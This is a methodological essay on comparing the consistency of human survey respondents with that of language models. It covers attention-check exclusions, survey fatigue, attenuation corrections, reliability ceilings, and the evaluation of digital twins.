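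Schmidtová and colleagues ran three pilot studies, recruited native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, and offered a bonus, but 76% of participants still failed their check. One of the blurbs used as a check promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. The task itself is probably the main reason so many people failed. Participants often marked too much, and when in-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, 32 were not errors. This problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as wrong.

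Many of those who failed may therefore have been trying but lost patience with a tedious search. An earlier group did an easier version of the hotel task, in which they only had to say whether a blurb contained an error and of what kind, and had one check to pass. Roughly two thirds passed, leaving 19 to 22 of the 30 people who judged each blurb.

Two of the three models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the same check. This supports the claim that models detect obvious errors more reliably than tired crowdworkers do, but it doesn't make them better judges overall. The o3-mini model found few of the errors, and GPT-4o, the third model, marked far too many, as the crowdworkers did.

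### An AI judge against the people who passed

The Pander Score measures how far a chatbot's support for a claim shifts towards what the user seems to believe. Two AI models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, read each reply and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely its writer seems to think the claim is. They also estimate how strongly the user's message leans towards the claim. In both cases, the score uses the average of the two models' estimates.

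Botas and colleagues tested these AI judges against people. In one study, 99 Prolific participants gave 1,883 ratings of chatbot replies. Only 45% passed both checks, and 71% of the ratings took less time than reading the text at 250 words a minute. After filtering and requiring at least four usable ratings per reply, 673 ratings remained. In the other study, 168 people gave 3,082 ratings of users' messages, of which 391 remained. The researchers lowered the minimum to three ratings per message in that study because requiring four would have left only 43 of the 200 messages.

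They then compared each person's ratings with the consensus of the other people, and the AI judge's ratings with the same consensus. The correlations were:

| What was rated | Held-out person | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim in a chatbot's reply | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Support for the claim in a user's message | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The AI judge has a clear lead on replies, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.15 to 0.30. The interval for messages is −0.02 to 0.12, so the lead there could be zero. Botas and colleagues think the messages were easier for people because they were shorter and another model had written them to lean a particular way.

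However, this comparison favors the AI judge, which was the average of two models and was scored by a method that discards items on which the two differ by more than 0.2. A fairer comparison would use the average of two people. If raters' errors are independent, the formula for averages suggests that two people would correlate with the rest at about 0.61 on replies and 0.84 on messages, so the AI judge would still lead on replies but not on messages.

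The filter also kept hurried ratings from people who had passed the checks. Some of the remaining gap on replies may therefore come from skimming, which would affect replies more because they take longer to read. The result is good evidence that the AI judge can replace one Prolific rater on this task, but weaker evidence that it reads replies better than a careful person does.

### What filtering costs

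Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* that passing attention checks was related to characteristics that matter in political research, such as age and education. Dropping everyone who fails therefore makes the sample less like the population.

Suppose that 40% of a sample are under 30, and that half of them pass the checks, compared with 90% of everyone else. After filtering, only 27% of the sample are under 30. If under-30s repeat their answers 75% of the time and older people 85%, the sample's overall repeat agreement rises from 81% to 82%. Filtering has little effect on consistency in this example, but it could change the sample's overall views on housing or pensions much more.

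Filtering can also bias experiments that give different groups different versions of a task. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) showed in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects Who Fail a Manipulation Check* that dropping people for failing a check they took after being assigned a version can seriously bias the result. Suppose half the participants read a short text and half a long one, and everyone then takes a check. More people will probably fail after the long text. Those who pass after reading it will be unusually patient, so the two groups will differ in patience as well as in what they read.

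The failure rate in Xu and colleagues' study varied between versions of the task. It was 1% among people working alone, zero among the 46 who saw the AI's two best guesses, and 5% among the 62 who worked through smaller questions that the AI wrote. Only three people failed in that last group, so the bias is probably negligible, but a stricter check could have made it serious.

People who pass an attention check are also a selected group, while researchers usually don't screen the model. Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, asked people and models whether an employee should follow a company rule, break it or refer the decision upwards. They mixed in dummy scenarios that told people which action to choose, and removed all the answers of anyone who got one wrong. When a model's answer was in an unusable format, they ran the model again.

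Rerunning a model until it gives a usable answer can greatly raise its measured consistency. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, "no" 10% of the time and something unusable 10% of the time. If the researcher counts unusable answers as mismatches, two answers match 65% of the time. If the researcher reruns the model until each answer is usable, they match 80% of the time.

Even strict filtering can leave some error in the remaining disagreement. After their exclusions, Kawarada and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.11 among the people judging each scenario. They take this low agreement as evidence that the scenarios are real dilemmas, which is plausible, since people can disagree for good reasons about when to break a rule. But each person judged a scenario only once, so some of the disagreement could still be random error.

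### Setting the same rules for people and models

Researchers should write their exclusion rules before they collect the main data. Collins and colleagues, for example, took their thresholds from pilot data, registered them in advance and recruited until enough people had passed. The rules should say how many misses lead to exclusion, whether a failure removes one answer or all of that person's answers, and what happens to questions that lose too many raters. Researchers who choose the rules after seeing the results can unintentionally raise or lower people's measured consistency by several points.

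Checks should come before the questions that measure consistency, and before researchers assign people to different versions of a task, so that the version can't affect who passes. An early check doesn't show whether people are still reading an hour later, and it can change how they answer afterwards. Earlier experiments had found that instructional manipulation checks changed how people approached reasoning tasks. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they also changed context effects in surveys, where earlier questions influence later answers. It found no change, and the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small one. An instructional manipulation check therefore seems safe at the start of an opinion survey, but a simple instructed response is the better choice before reasoning problems.

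Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several attention checks and reporting results at different levels of attention. The reported results should include one set with nobody removed. Suppose that 70% of a sample are attentive and repeat their answers 82% of the time, 20% click at random, and 10% always say yes. Suppose that attentive people pass a five-option instructed-response item 95% of the time, and that "yes" is never its correct answer.

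| Rule | Share of sample kept | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100% | 77% |
| Pass one check | 71% | 80% |
| Pass two checks | 64% | 82% |

A model with 79% repeat agreement would be more consistent than the full sample but less consistent than both filtered samples, so reporting only one human figure would hide the most important result, which is that the comparison depends on the screening. If human agreement levels off as the screening rule gets stricter, the rule has probably removed most of the careless answers, but if agreement keeps rising, the rule may be starting to select unusually consistent people.

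The screening level that deserves the most weight depends on the claim. For a company considering replacing its crowdworkers, the most relevant results are those at the screening level it would actually use. Claims about attentive people require the filtered data.

Finally, the same rules should apply to models and people. Models can take the same checks, as they did in the hotel study, and researchers can exclude any that fail. Moore and colleagues similarly excluded models that couldn't answer multiple-choice questions. If a model gets a second attempt after an unusable answer, people should get one after a missed check, or neither should. An analysis that drops items on which two models disagree should also drop items on which two people disagree.

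Recent models still give unusable answers often enough to matter. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 978 of the 11,172 prompts that Botas and colleagues sent it, about 9%, while each of the other 17 models had at most 26 empty or failed replies. To check whether uneven losses affected their ranking of eight leading models, Botas and colleagues recalculated it using only the prompts that remained in the data for all eight. That left 2,434 of the 5,001 ordinary conversational prompts, and the only models to change places were three that were already statistically tied. A study that compares people with models can run the same check, using only the questions that both the people and the models answered properly.

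## Survey length and fatigue

Someone who reads every word on the first page of a survey may be skimming by the tenth. Consistency studies are especially prone to this because they need many similar questions. To test whether a person's preferences among 20 snacks are consistent, a researcher can ask them to choose between every pair, which takes 190 questions. Asking each question twice, to measure random error, takes 380. Tests of paraphrase consistency are just as repetitive.

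Pay can make this worse. If a task pays $5, a participant who takes half an hour to do it carefully earns $10 an hour, and one who clicks through in ten minutes earns $30 an hour.

### Good enough answers

Satisficing means giving an acceptable answer with the least effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys in 1991. To answer a question properly, people have to work out what it means, search their memory, form a judgement and find the option that fits. People who satisfice mildly do each step less thoroughly and may take the first option that seems reasonable. People who satisfice strongly skip the memory search and the judgement, and choose the middle option or whatever they chose last time.

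Attention checks mostly catch strong satisficing. Mild satisficers still read the questions and will pass, but their answers depend more on how the questions are laid out. If they take the first reasonable option, they will give the same answer when a question is repeated and a different one when the options are reversed. Satisficing can therefore raise a person's repeat consistency while lowering their paraphrase consistency.

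### Evidence that later answers get worse

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied where the questions appeared in it. Fewer people started and finished when the announced time was longer. When questions came later in the survey, people answered them faster, wrote less in open text boxes, and gave more uniform answers to questions laid out in a grid.

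In *Will the questions ever end?*, Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2021) studied how a person's carelessness grows over the course of a questionnaire. They estimated that an online questionnaire should have at most 176 items if at least 90% of participants are to answer no more than a fifth of them carelessly. The snack study with repeats has more than twice that many, though choosing a snack is quicker than rating a statement about oneself.

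Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, present a method for finding the point at which a person stops paying attention to a survey. It trains a small neural network to learn how answers to related items usually go together, then looks for an item after which a person's answers stop fitting those patterns or start repeating a fixed sequence. They applied it to about 21,000 people who had answered a 300-item personality test online. Depending on how strict they made the criterion, the method flagged 0.8% to 3.8% of people, whose carelessness began on average around item 145.

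Those percentages are probably too low because the researcher who collected the data had already removed 1,455 people for long runs of identical answers, the method can't detect people who were careless from the start, and it missed many random clickers in simulations. One participant seems to have improved, answering carelessly until about item 63 and attentively after that.

The strongest evidence comes from much longer interviews. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi face to face for around two and a half hours. They randomized the order of three blocks of questions, so some people reached a given question up to about 30 minutes later than others, and scaled the effects of this delay up to a full hour.

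For open questions, such as how many gifts of money someone had made, an extra hour of interviewing beforehand cut the number of items people reported by 26% to 64% in four of five categories. The effect was smaller when the interviewer read out a list of items. People were 10% to 19% less likely to report an item in four of nine categories, with no clear effect in the other five. Reported spending on food fell by 25%. If a researcher asked about food near the start of one interview and near the end of the next, people would seem to have changed their diets even if they had not.

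In phone surveys of 30 to 40 minutes, answers got worse as the survey went on, even among people who had done several rounds before. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign of mental tiredness. If people were only saying "no" to skip the follow-up questions, those who already knew the questionnaire would have done so from the start, and their answers wouldn't have got worse. Jeong and colleagues don't rule out satisficing, because people also left out things that are hard to forget, such as livestock.

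### Surveys in which people didn't tire

Researchers who study choices between options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road, have mostly found less fatigue. They often cite a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly in which people's choices became noisier over as many as 16 tasks, but its finding on fatigue came from a single dataset. Daly returned to the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012), using five surveys from the UK, Denmark, Australia and the United States. About 7,200 people each made eight to 16 choices in random order.

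Their measure was scale, which says how much weight the real merits of the options carry against random error. In their model the appeal of an option is

U = α × V + ε

where V is its value to the person, ε is random error and α is the scale, which can differ from one task to the next. With two options whose values differ by d, the chance of picking the worse one is 1 / (1 + exp(α × d)). If d = 2, that chance is 12% at α = 1 and 17% at α = 0.8. Falling scale is therefore the same thing as a rising random error rate.

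Hess and colleagues found no clear downward trend in scale in any of the surveys. In several samples it rose, which suggests that people were learning how to do the task. The first answers were sometimes the worst. For example, Danish travellers who weren't commuting chose the left-hand option so often in their first task that travel time had no significant effect on their choices.

Two experiments with very long questionnaires also found that placing questions late did little harm. Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022), in *Stop With the Questions Already!*, placed the same set of scales either at the beginning or at the end of more than 300 items, and also asked someone who knew each participant to describe them. The scales performed about equally well in both positions. Two of the same researchers had proposed the 176-item limit a year earlier. *Survey item placement has little effect on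 data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports five surveys, with a total of 15,159 people, that randomly placed questions and experiments early, in the middle or late. Placement generally had modest effects on data quality, some positive and some negative, and the experiments' results stayed about the same.

By contrast, *The Effect of Question Positioning on Data Quality in Web Surveys* (Neuert, 2024) found worse answers at the end of a questionnaire in both an eye-tracking experiment and an online survey. A master's thesis, *Tired of Survey Fatigue?*, found that scales were less reliable when they came later in the questionnaire.

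Survey length probably explains part of the disagreement, since sixteen choices take minutes and a living-standards interview takes hours. Several of the choice experiments that Hess and colleagues reviewed found both learning over the first six to ten tasks and fatigue afterwards. Practice also helps more with an unfamiliar task, such as trading travel time against tolls, than with rating oneself on another five-point scale. Difficulty matters too, and people in the hotel study lost patience with longer descriptions.

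Some of the earlier fatigue findings may result from flawed study design. If every participant gets the tasks in the same order and the hard ones come last, the answers will show signs of fatigue even if the participants aren't tired. Hess and colleagues aren't sure that most earlier studies avoided this. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) attribute part of the disagreement among findings to how researchers allow for differences between people in their statistical models.

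The choice of outcome matters most for consistency studies, because single answers can get much noisier while an experiment's result barely changes. Suppose two groups' true answers to a yes-or-no question differ by ten percentage points. With a random error rate of 5%, the observed difference is nine points, and with 15% it is seven. Even with 1,500 people in each group, the standard error of each estimated difference would be about 1.8 points, so a researcher could easily miss the change. But agreement between people's first and repeat answers to the question would fall from about 90% to about 75%. So a finding that question position hardly affects experiments or scale scores doesn't show that it hardly affects repeat consistency.

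### One sitting against many fresh conversations

In a typical comparison, people answer every question in one sitting, while the model gets each one in a new conversation. The model therefore answers its hundredth question under the same conditions as its first, whereas a person may be tired by then.

Suppose that people's random error rate on yes-or-no questions rises steadily from 5% at the start of a session to 15% at the end. If the error rates on the two occasions are e₁ and e₂, then

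agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

People's two answers to a repeated question match 90.5% of the time if both come near the start, 74.5% if both come near the end, and 81.5% if one comes at each end. If the researcher scatters the repeats at random through the session, average agreement is about 82%. A model that departs from its usual answer 8% of the time in every conversation matches itself 85% of the time. It is less consistent than people if both questions come early and more consistent under the other three arrangements, although only the placement of the questions has changed. These error rates are only for illustration, and a ten-point rise in people's error rate during the session would be steep for a short survey.

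The pattern also depends on who tires. An average error rate of 15% at the end could mean that everybody has become a little sloppier, or that two people in nine have given up and the rest are as careful as ever. The table compares these cases, assuming that half the sample usually says yes.

| What happens by the end | Both answers early | Both answers late | One early, one late |
|---|---|---|---|
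| Everyone's error rate rises to 15% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| 22% of people click at random | 90.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 22% of people say yes to everything | 90.5% | 92.6% | 81.5% |

In the bottom row, fatigue makes people look more consistent. The last column never changes because everyone has the same early error rate, so agreement depends only on the average error rate of the late answers. Asking the same question at both ends of the survey is therefore a good way to detect fatigue, but it mixes answers from fresh and tired people. A researcher who used the usual formula to infer an error rate from the 81.5% agreement would get about 10%, which is wrong for both the start and the end of the survey.

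The figure for human consistency should include answers people give when tired if a model would replace staff who label data for eight hours a day, but not if the claim is about how settled people's opinions are.

### Limiting fatigue and measuring it

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer questions. Cutting the 20 snacks to ten reduces the number of pairs from 190 to 45, or 90 if each pair is asked twice. Researchers can also give each participant only some of the questions and recruit more people, but this doesn't work for measuring coherence, because the same person has to answer every question in a linked set. Small cuts may not help much. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that when researchers in Austria shortened a European Social Survey questionnaire from about 50 minutes to 35, the response rate was only slightly higher. Yentes (2015), in *Attention and Data Quality in Online Surveys*,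 found that longer surveys reduced attention and that neither a progress bar nor telling people how long the survey would take helped.

Splitting a survey into sessions works if people recover in between. In the example, stopping halfway and finishing another day would keep the error rate between 5% and 10% and raise average agreement with randomly placed repeats from 82% to 86%. Toubia and colleagues ran four sessions, which averaged between 24 and 45 minutes each. They paid $37 to each person who completed all four. Including payments to people who dropped out, the total was about $40 per finisher by the published rates, before the platform's fees.

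Toubia and colleagues paid participants a flat $6 or $7 per session and a $10 bonus for completing all four. The bonus rewards people for coming back, but the flat fee still gives the highest hourly rate to whoever finishes fastest. Paying by the minute would reward people for leaving the page open. Bonuses for correct answers suit factual questions but are useless for opinions. A bonus for matching earlier answers would do harm, because it would reward people for writing those answers down.

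Asking the questions in random order doesn't reduce fatigue, but it spreads the answers people give when tired evenly over the questions, so that no question looks less consistent just because it came last. It also lets the researcher compare answers to the same question at different points in the survey, as Jeong and colleagues did. Because random order can put a question right next to its repeat, the software should enforce a minimum gap. A few practice questions at the start would keep errors like those the Danish travellers made out of the results.

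To measure fatigue, researchers can repeat some questions within the first part of the session and others within the last, assigning questions to each part at random. In the example, the early pairs would match 90.5% of the time and the late pairs 74.5%, which correspond to error rates of 5% and 15%. About 200 pairs in each part are plenty to detect a gap that large, but detecting a four-point gap in match rates with the usual 80% probability takes roughly 1,450. Researchers should also ask some questions once early and once late, because tired people who say yes to everything will give matching answers in the late pairs, which can hide their fatigue.

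Welz and Alfons suggest keeping each person's attentive answers and treating the rest as missing, which keeps more data than dropping the person. Their method relies partly on inconsistency, so researchers should run it on items other than the ones they use to measure consistency, as with contradictory item pairs.

Finally, researchers can give the model the whole questionnaire in one long conversation, as people experience it. The growing text can make a model's answers either more or less consistent, as it did in Tosato and colleagues' tests. To keep the model from copying its first answers, researchers should run the questionnaire in two separate conversations, each in its own random order, and compare them. A long conversation costs more than a new conversation for each question, because the software resends the earlier exchanges every time. For 100 questions with 100 tokens per exchange,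 the long conversation processes about 505,000 tokens instead of 10,000, but it is usually much cheaper than a second session with people.

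## Correcting for unreliable human data

Screening and shorter surveys reduce the random error in people's answers but never remove all of it. Researchers can estimate how much is left and what a comparison would have shown without it. Psychologists have made such corrections since Charles Spearman published the first one in 1904.

### How error weakens a correlation

Suppose a model predicts how anxious each of 500 people is, and a researcher correlates its scores with the people's own questionnaire scores. Random error in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero. Spearman's formula gives the size of the loss:

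observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, and the true correlation is the one between their stable parts. If the true correlation is 0.90, and the reliability is 0.75 for the people's scores and 0.87 for the model's, the researcher will see

0.90 × √(0.75 × 0.87) ≈ 0.73

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random error does not change the covariance but increases both standard deviations, which shrinks the correlation. To correct for this, the researcher divides the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. This formula follows from classical test theory, and psychologists call it the correction for attenuation.

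The researcher also has to decide whether to correct for the model's error as well as the human error. Correcting only for the human error, by dividing 0.73 by √0.75, gives 0.84, which estimates how well the model's actual answers track people's settled anxiety. Correcting for both gives 0.90, which estimates how well the model would do if its answers were averaged over very many runs. The higher figure leaves out the model's own variation, so it is fair only if someone intends to average the answers.

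Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how exciting a word is. For every model, the average of five randomly sampled answers predicted published human ratings better than a single answer at temperature 0. The correlation was higher by 0.03 on average.

### How many raters are enough

A perfect predictor has no error of its own and a true correlation of 1, so the formula gives it a correlation of √R with the human data, where R is the reliability of those data. This is the reliability ceiling, which is 0.87 when R is 0.75.

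Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging several people's answers. Psychologists call the formula for the reliability of an average, nR / (1 + (n − 1)R), the Spearman-Brown formula. With R as the reliability of one rater, solving it for n gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R\*:

n = R\*(1 − R) / (R(1 − R\*))

In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 Prolific participants to rate from 0 to 6 how strongly they associate a property with a word, such as visible movement with "bus". Participants saw the word alone, in a sentence meant to weaken the association ("the bus was parked at the station") or in one meant to strengthen it ("the bus sped down the highway"). Four open models, now old, rated the same items, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

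| | Word alone | Weakening sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of the average of eight raters | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ceiling for predicting that average | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Raters needed for a reliability of 0.90 | 14 | 25 | 29 |
| Models' correlation with the average | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Models' correlation as a share of the ceiling | 80% | 81% | 75% |

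Many studies collect three ratings per item. If a single rater's reliability is 0.24, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.49, so even a perfect model would correlate only 0.70 with that average.

Kolling and colleagues also set aside four people's ratings and compared how well the models and one other person predicted the average of those ratings. The other person's ratings correlated between 0.37 and 0.54 with that average, depending on the condition, and the models' ratings correlated between 0.56 and 0.68. The models therefore beat a single human rater in all three conditions but fell 19% to 25% short of the ceiling. Kolling and colleagues express the result more usefully as the number of people whose average would do as well as the models. That number was 2.6 for words alone and between four and five for words in sentences.

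The reliability in this table measures agreement between raters, so the ceiling applies to predicting the average person, not to how consistent any one rater was. The ceiling also assumes that the raters come from the same pool. An older set of published human ratings reached only 84% of the ceiling on the words shown alone. The models' 80% is therefore close to the result for a second group of people, although that group's ratings also contained some error.

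### Why a retest is not a ceiling

When researchers score exact matches instead of correlations, they often use people's retest agreement as the upper limit. A model could exceed that limit, because a repeated answer contains random error of its own and a perfect prediction doesn't.

Take yes-or-no questions with a random error rate of e = 0.10. Two answers from the same person match 82% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the person's usual answer every time, and the person's recorded answer is their usual one 90% of the time. Its score as a share of retest agreement is

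0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 110%

The ratio reaches a maximum of about 121% when the error rate e is 0.29 and returns to 100% when people answer by tossing a coin.

A model that scores exactly 100% of retest agreement still makes mistakes about people's usual answers. If a person departs from their usual answer 10% of the time (e = 0.10), the model would have an accuracy of 82%. It would give the person's usual answer 90% of the time, so its error rate would be the same as the person's own.

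Correlations have the same problem, because a retest correlation estimates the reliability R, while a predictor's correlation with people's answers can be as high as √R. When Park and colleagues had people repeat a set of money games after two weeks, their choices correlated 0.44 with their earlier ones. A perfect predictor of their stable tendencies could have reached a correlation of 0.66, about 150% of the retest figure.

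How far retest agreement falls below the true ceiling depends on how errors are spread across people. Retest agreement is also 82% if 64% of people never make errors and the other 36% answer at random. A perfect predictor would then be right about everyone in the first group and half the time about the rest, or 82% overall, so the ceiling would equal retest agreement. An agreement of 82% on yes-or-no questions is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 82% to 90%.

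### Digital twins and the 88% figure

A digital twin is a model set up to answer as one particular person, usually by giving it that person's answers to earlier questions. Researchers often report a twin's accuracy as a share of the person's retest agreement, which is how closely the person's answers match when they are asked the same questions again. Toubia and colleagues found that their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for people repeating their own answers, and reported the ratio as about 88%.

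If all the questions had been yes-or-no and everyone had the same error rate, the ceiling would be about 90%, and the twins would have reached 80% of it. But many of the questions had numerical answers, which Toubia and colleagues scored by closeness. Both of a person's answers to such a question contain error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the two answers are on average about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the person's usual answer, so an average retest score of 81.7% would put the ceiling at about 87%. The twins probably reached between 80% and 88% of the ceiling.

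The ratio also gives credit for guessing. Random answers were 59.2% accurate by this scoring, which is already 72% of the retest figure. Measured from that starting point, the twins covered

(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 56%

of the distance between guessing and a person's own second answer. That is a less flattering number than 88%, and a more informative one.

Even the improvement over guessing is weak evidence that a twin resembles its own person. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited Toubia and colleagues' participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared their answers with their twins', this time running the twins on GPT-4.1. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, against 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Nearly nine tenths of the gain over random answers came from predicting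 how people in general respond.

Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and its person's answer averaged only 0.20. Accuracy and correlation can differ because they measure different things. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model that answers 3 for both people and one that answers 3 and 5 are equally accurate, since both are off by one point each time, but only the second model's answers reflect the difference between the two people.

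Spearman's formula helps show whether noise in the human answers could explain such a low correlation. If single answers had a reliability of 0.50, correcting for that noise would raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.28. For the true correlation to be 0.90, the reliability would have to be about 0.05, meaning the answers were nearly all noise. Retests of the same participants rule out reliability that low, so most of the shortfall comes from the twins.

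Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked for the same weakness in Toubia and colleagues' original data. They used 12 experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question. For each experiment, they subtracted the average answer to each version, then correlated the remaining variation in people's answers with that in the twins' answers. The median correlation was 0.028, and only two of the 12 correlations exceeded 0.10.

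In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a gamble changes how many people accept it, the twins reproduced the effect of the wording well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people were more willing to gamble. The highest of the 12 correlations was 0.26. Even unlimited predictions from twins with that correlation would improve the precision of a study's estimate no more than recruiting 7% more people would.

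In a follow-up on American politics, newer models (including GPT-5.4) and fuller personal profiles improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a study would need.

Retest agreement remains a sensible benchmark for one practical decision, a company's choice between asking its customers a question again and asking their AI twins. The company wants to know which better predicts the customers' original answers, and it can compare the two accuracy figures directly.

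### Answers that fit together too well

Many comparisons use a third kind of reliability estimate, which needs neither a second session nor a second rater. Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, or how strongly people's answers to the items of one questionnaire go together. (It has no connection with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters.) For a questionnaire with k items,

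alpha = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the items' variances, and Cronbach's alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total score varies more and alpha rises towards 1. With ten items of equal variance, an average correlation of 0.23 between items gives an alpha of 0.75, and an average correlation of 0.40 gives 0.87.

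Those two alphas are the averages that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found for people and for models in *From Five Dimensions to Many*. They gave several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers of 816 Chinese participants to a 20-item personality questionnaire. The models then answered nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and coping, as each participant would. Alpha was higher for the models than for the people on 16 of 18 scales.

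The models also exaggerated the links between scales. If stress and anxiety were related in people, they were more strongly related in the models' answers. Across all pairs of scales, Gemini's correlations were about 1.4 times as large as people's.

Liu and colleagues attribute both results to noise in the human data. On their account a model acts like an idealised participant who never misreads an item or has a bad day, so its answers show the connections that human error blurs. They offer three pieces of evidence:

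- When they corrected the human correlations for attenuation, the models' correlations were no longer exaggerated, and the ratio fell to about 1.0.
- Correlations were about 8% stronger among the 309 participants who hadn't rushed than in the full sample.
- When they added random noise to predictions from a simple statistical model, its exaggeration shrank from 1.55 to 1.12.

The rival explanation is that models impose a tidier pattern than people have. People are often stressed for reasons unrelated to their personality, such as a new baby or a bad landlord. The models had only the 20 personality answers, so they based every answer about stress, coping or anxiety on those. Scores based on the same few facts will correlate strongly even if the human data contained no error.

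The evidence for the noise account is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations but not the models', although the models' alpha of 0.87 also implies some error. Using the average reliabilities, correcting both sides would leave the models' correlations roughly

1.41 × 0.75 / 0.87 ≈ 1.2

times as large as people's. (The 1.41 is Gemini's ratio for the nine predicted questionnaires alone.) Noise would then explain about half of the exaggeration. Removing people who rushed had only a small effect, although some of those who remained may still have been careless.

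The noise experiment shows that adding error weakens correlations, which is true of any scores. The more informative result is that, before any noise was added, a linear regression exaggerated the human correlations by a factor of 1.55, more than Gemini did. The regression can't have imagined an idealised person, but like Gemini it predicted every scale from the same 20 answers.

The models' scores also weren't close to the participants' own underlying scores. In the runs that used only the 20 personality answers, scores from the best of five models correlated 0.44 on average with people's actual scores, or about 0.55 after correcting for measurement error in both. This is no criticism of the models, because 20 answers can't reveal everything about a person's stress. But it means that the models' consistent answers describe a typical person with that personality, not the individual with the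 noise removed.

Studies of digital twins support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of their 164 outcomes. Removing noise would explain some of this compression. If people's answers have a reliability of 0.75, error-free answers would have 87% of their standard deviation. But the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information (0.175 apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they imitated (0.252 apart). Noise in people's answers accounts for part of the second distance, but the pattern still suggests that the twins' answers had shrunk towards the model's default.

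Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used four more recent models and examined how strongly each item in a personality questionnaire contributes to the trait it is supposed to measure. In one of their two datasets, more than half of the items contributed differently for the digital twins than for people, often more strongly for the twins. Stretching the twins' answers to match the spread of the human ones did not recover the missing variety, and it made the match between individual answers worse.

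Noise in human answers probably lowers people's alpha, and a study that ignores this will overstate how much more coherent models are. But a high alpha from a model is poor evidence that the model has found what people really think. Alpha can mislead for people too, since careless answers sometimes raise it.

### Separating lasting differences from noise

A single reliability figure puts every unwanted difference into one error term. A variance-component model splits it up. Kriegmair and Wulff used one on 74.9 million ratings, which ten open models produced by rating about 107,000 words, five times each at a temperature of 1. They treated each rating as a sum:

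rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + residual

The word term is what all the models share, such as rating "storm" as more exciting than "spoon". The model term is a response habit, such as rating everything a point higher than the other models do. The word-by-model term, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy, is a model's consistent response to a particular word. The residual is whatever changes from one run to the next.

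Suppose model A rates "storm" 6 and "spoon" 2 on every run, and model B rates them 7 and 3 on every run. B differs from A only in its habit of rating both words one point higher. If model C rates both words 4 on every run, it differs from A in how it responds to each word. If model D rates "storm" 5 on one run and 7 on the next, that difference is noise. We need repeated runs to tell stable differences like C's from noise like D's.

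On average across the 14 scales, the word term accounted for 32.1% of the variance and idiosyncrasy for 16.9%. Response habits and noise made up the remaining half. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. It was also systematic, because a model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other models' unusual ratings.

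In Kahneman and colleagues' terms for people, a response habit is level noise, idiosyncrasy is pattern noise and the residual is occasion noise. A researcher who has separate estimates of these components can calculate a model's repeat consistency or its agreement with other models, and compare it with the matching human figure.

Kriegmair and Wulff couldn't make that comparison because the published human ratings were averaged over people. The closest human figure is Kolling and colleagues' single-rater reliability of 0.40 for words alone, which means that raters have 40% of the variance in common, a little more than the models' 32.1%. But Kolling and colleagues chose words that ranged from weak to strong associations, which raises the share, so the difference doesn't show that people agree more than the models do.

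Estimating all the terms for people would require each person to rate the same words at least twice. Having 50 people each rate 100 words twice would cost about $1,300 before platform fees, at the pace and hourly pay in Kolling and colleagues' study. The sessions would need to be some time apart. Otherwise, people could remember and repeat their first ratings, and noise would be mistaken for idiosyncrasy.

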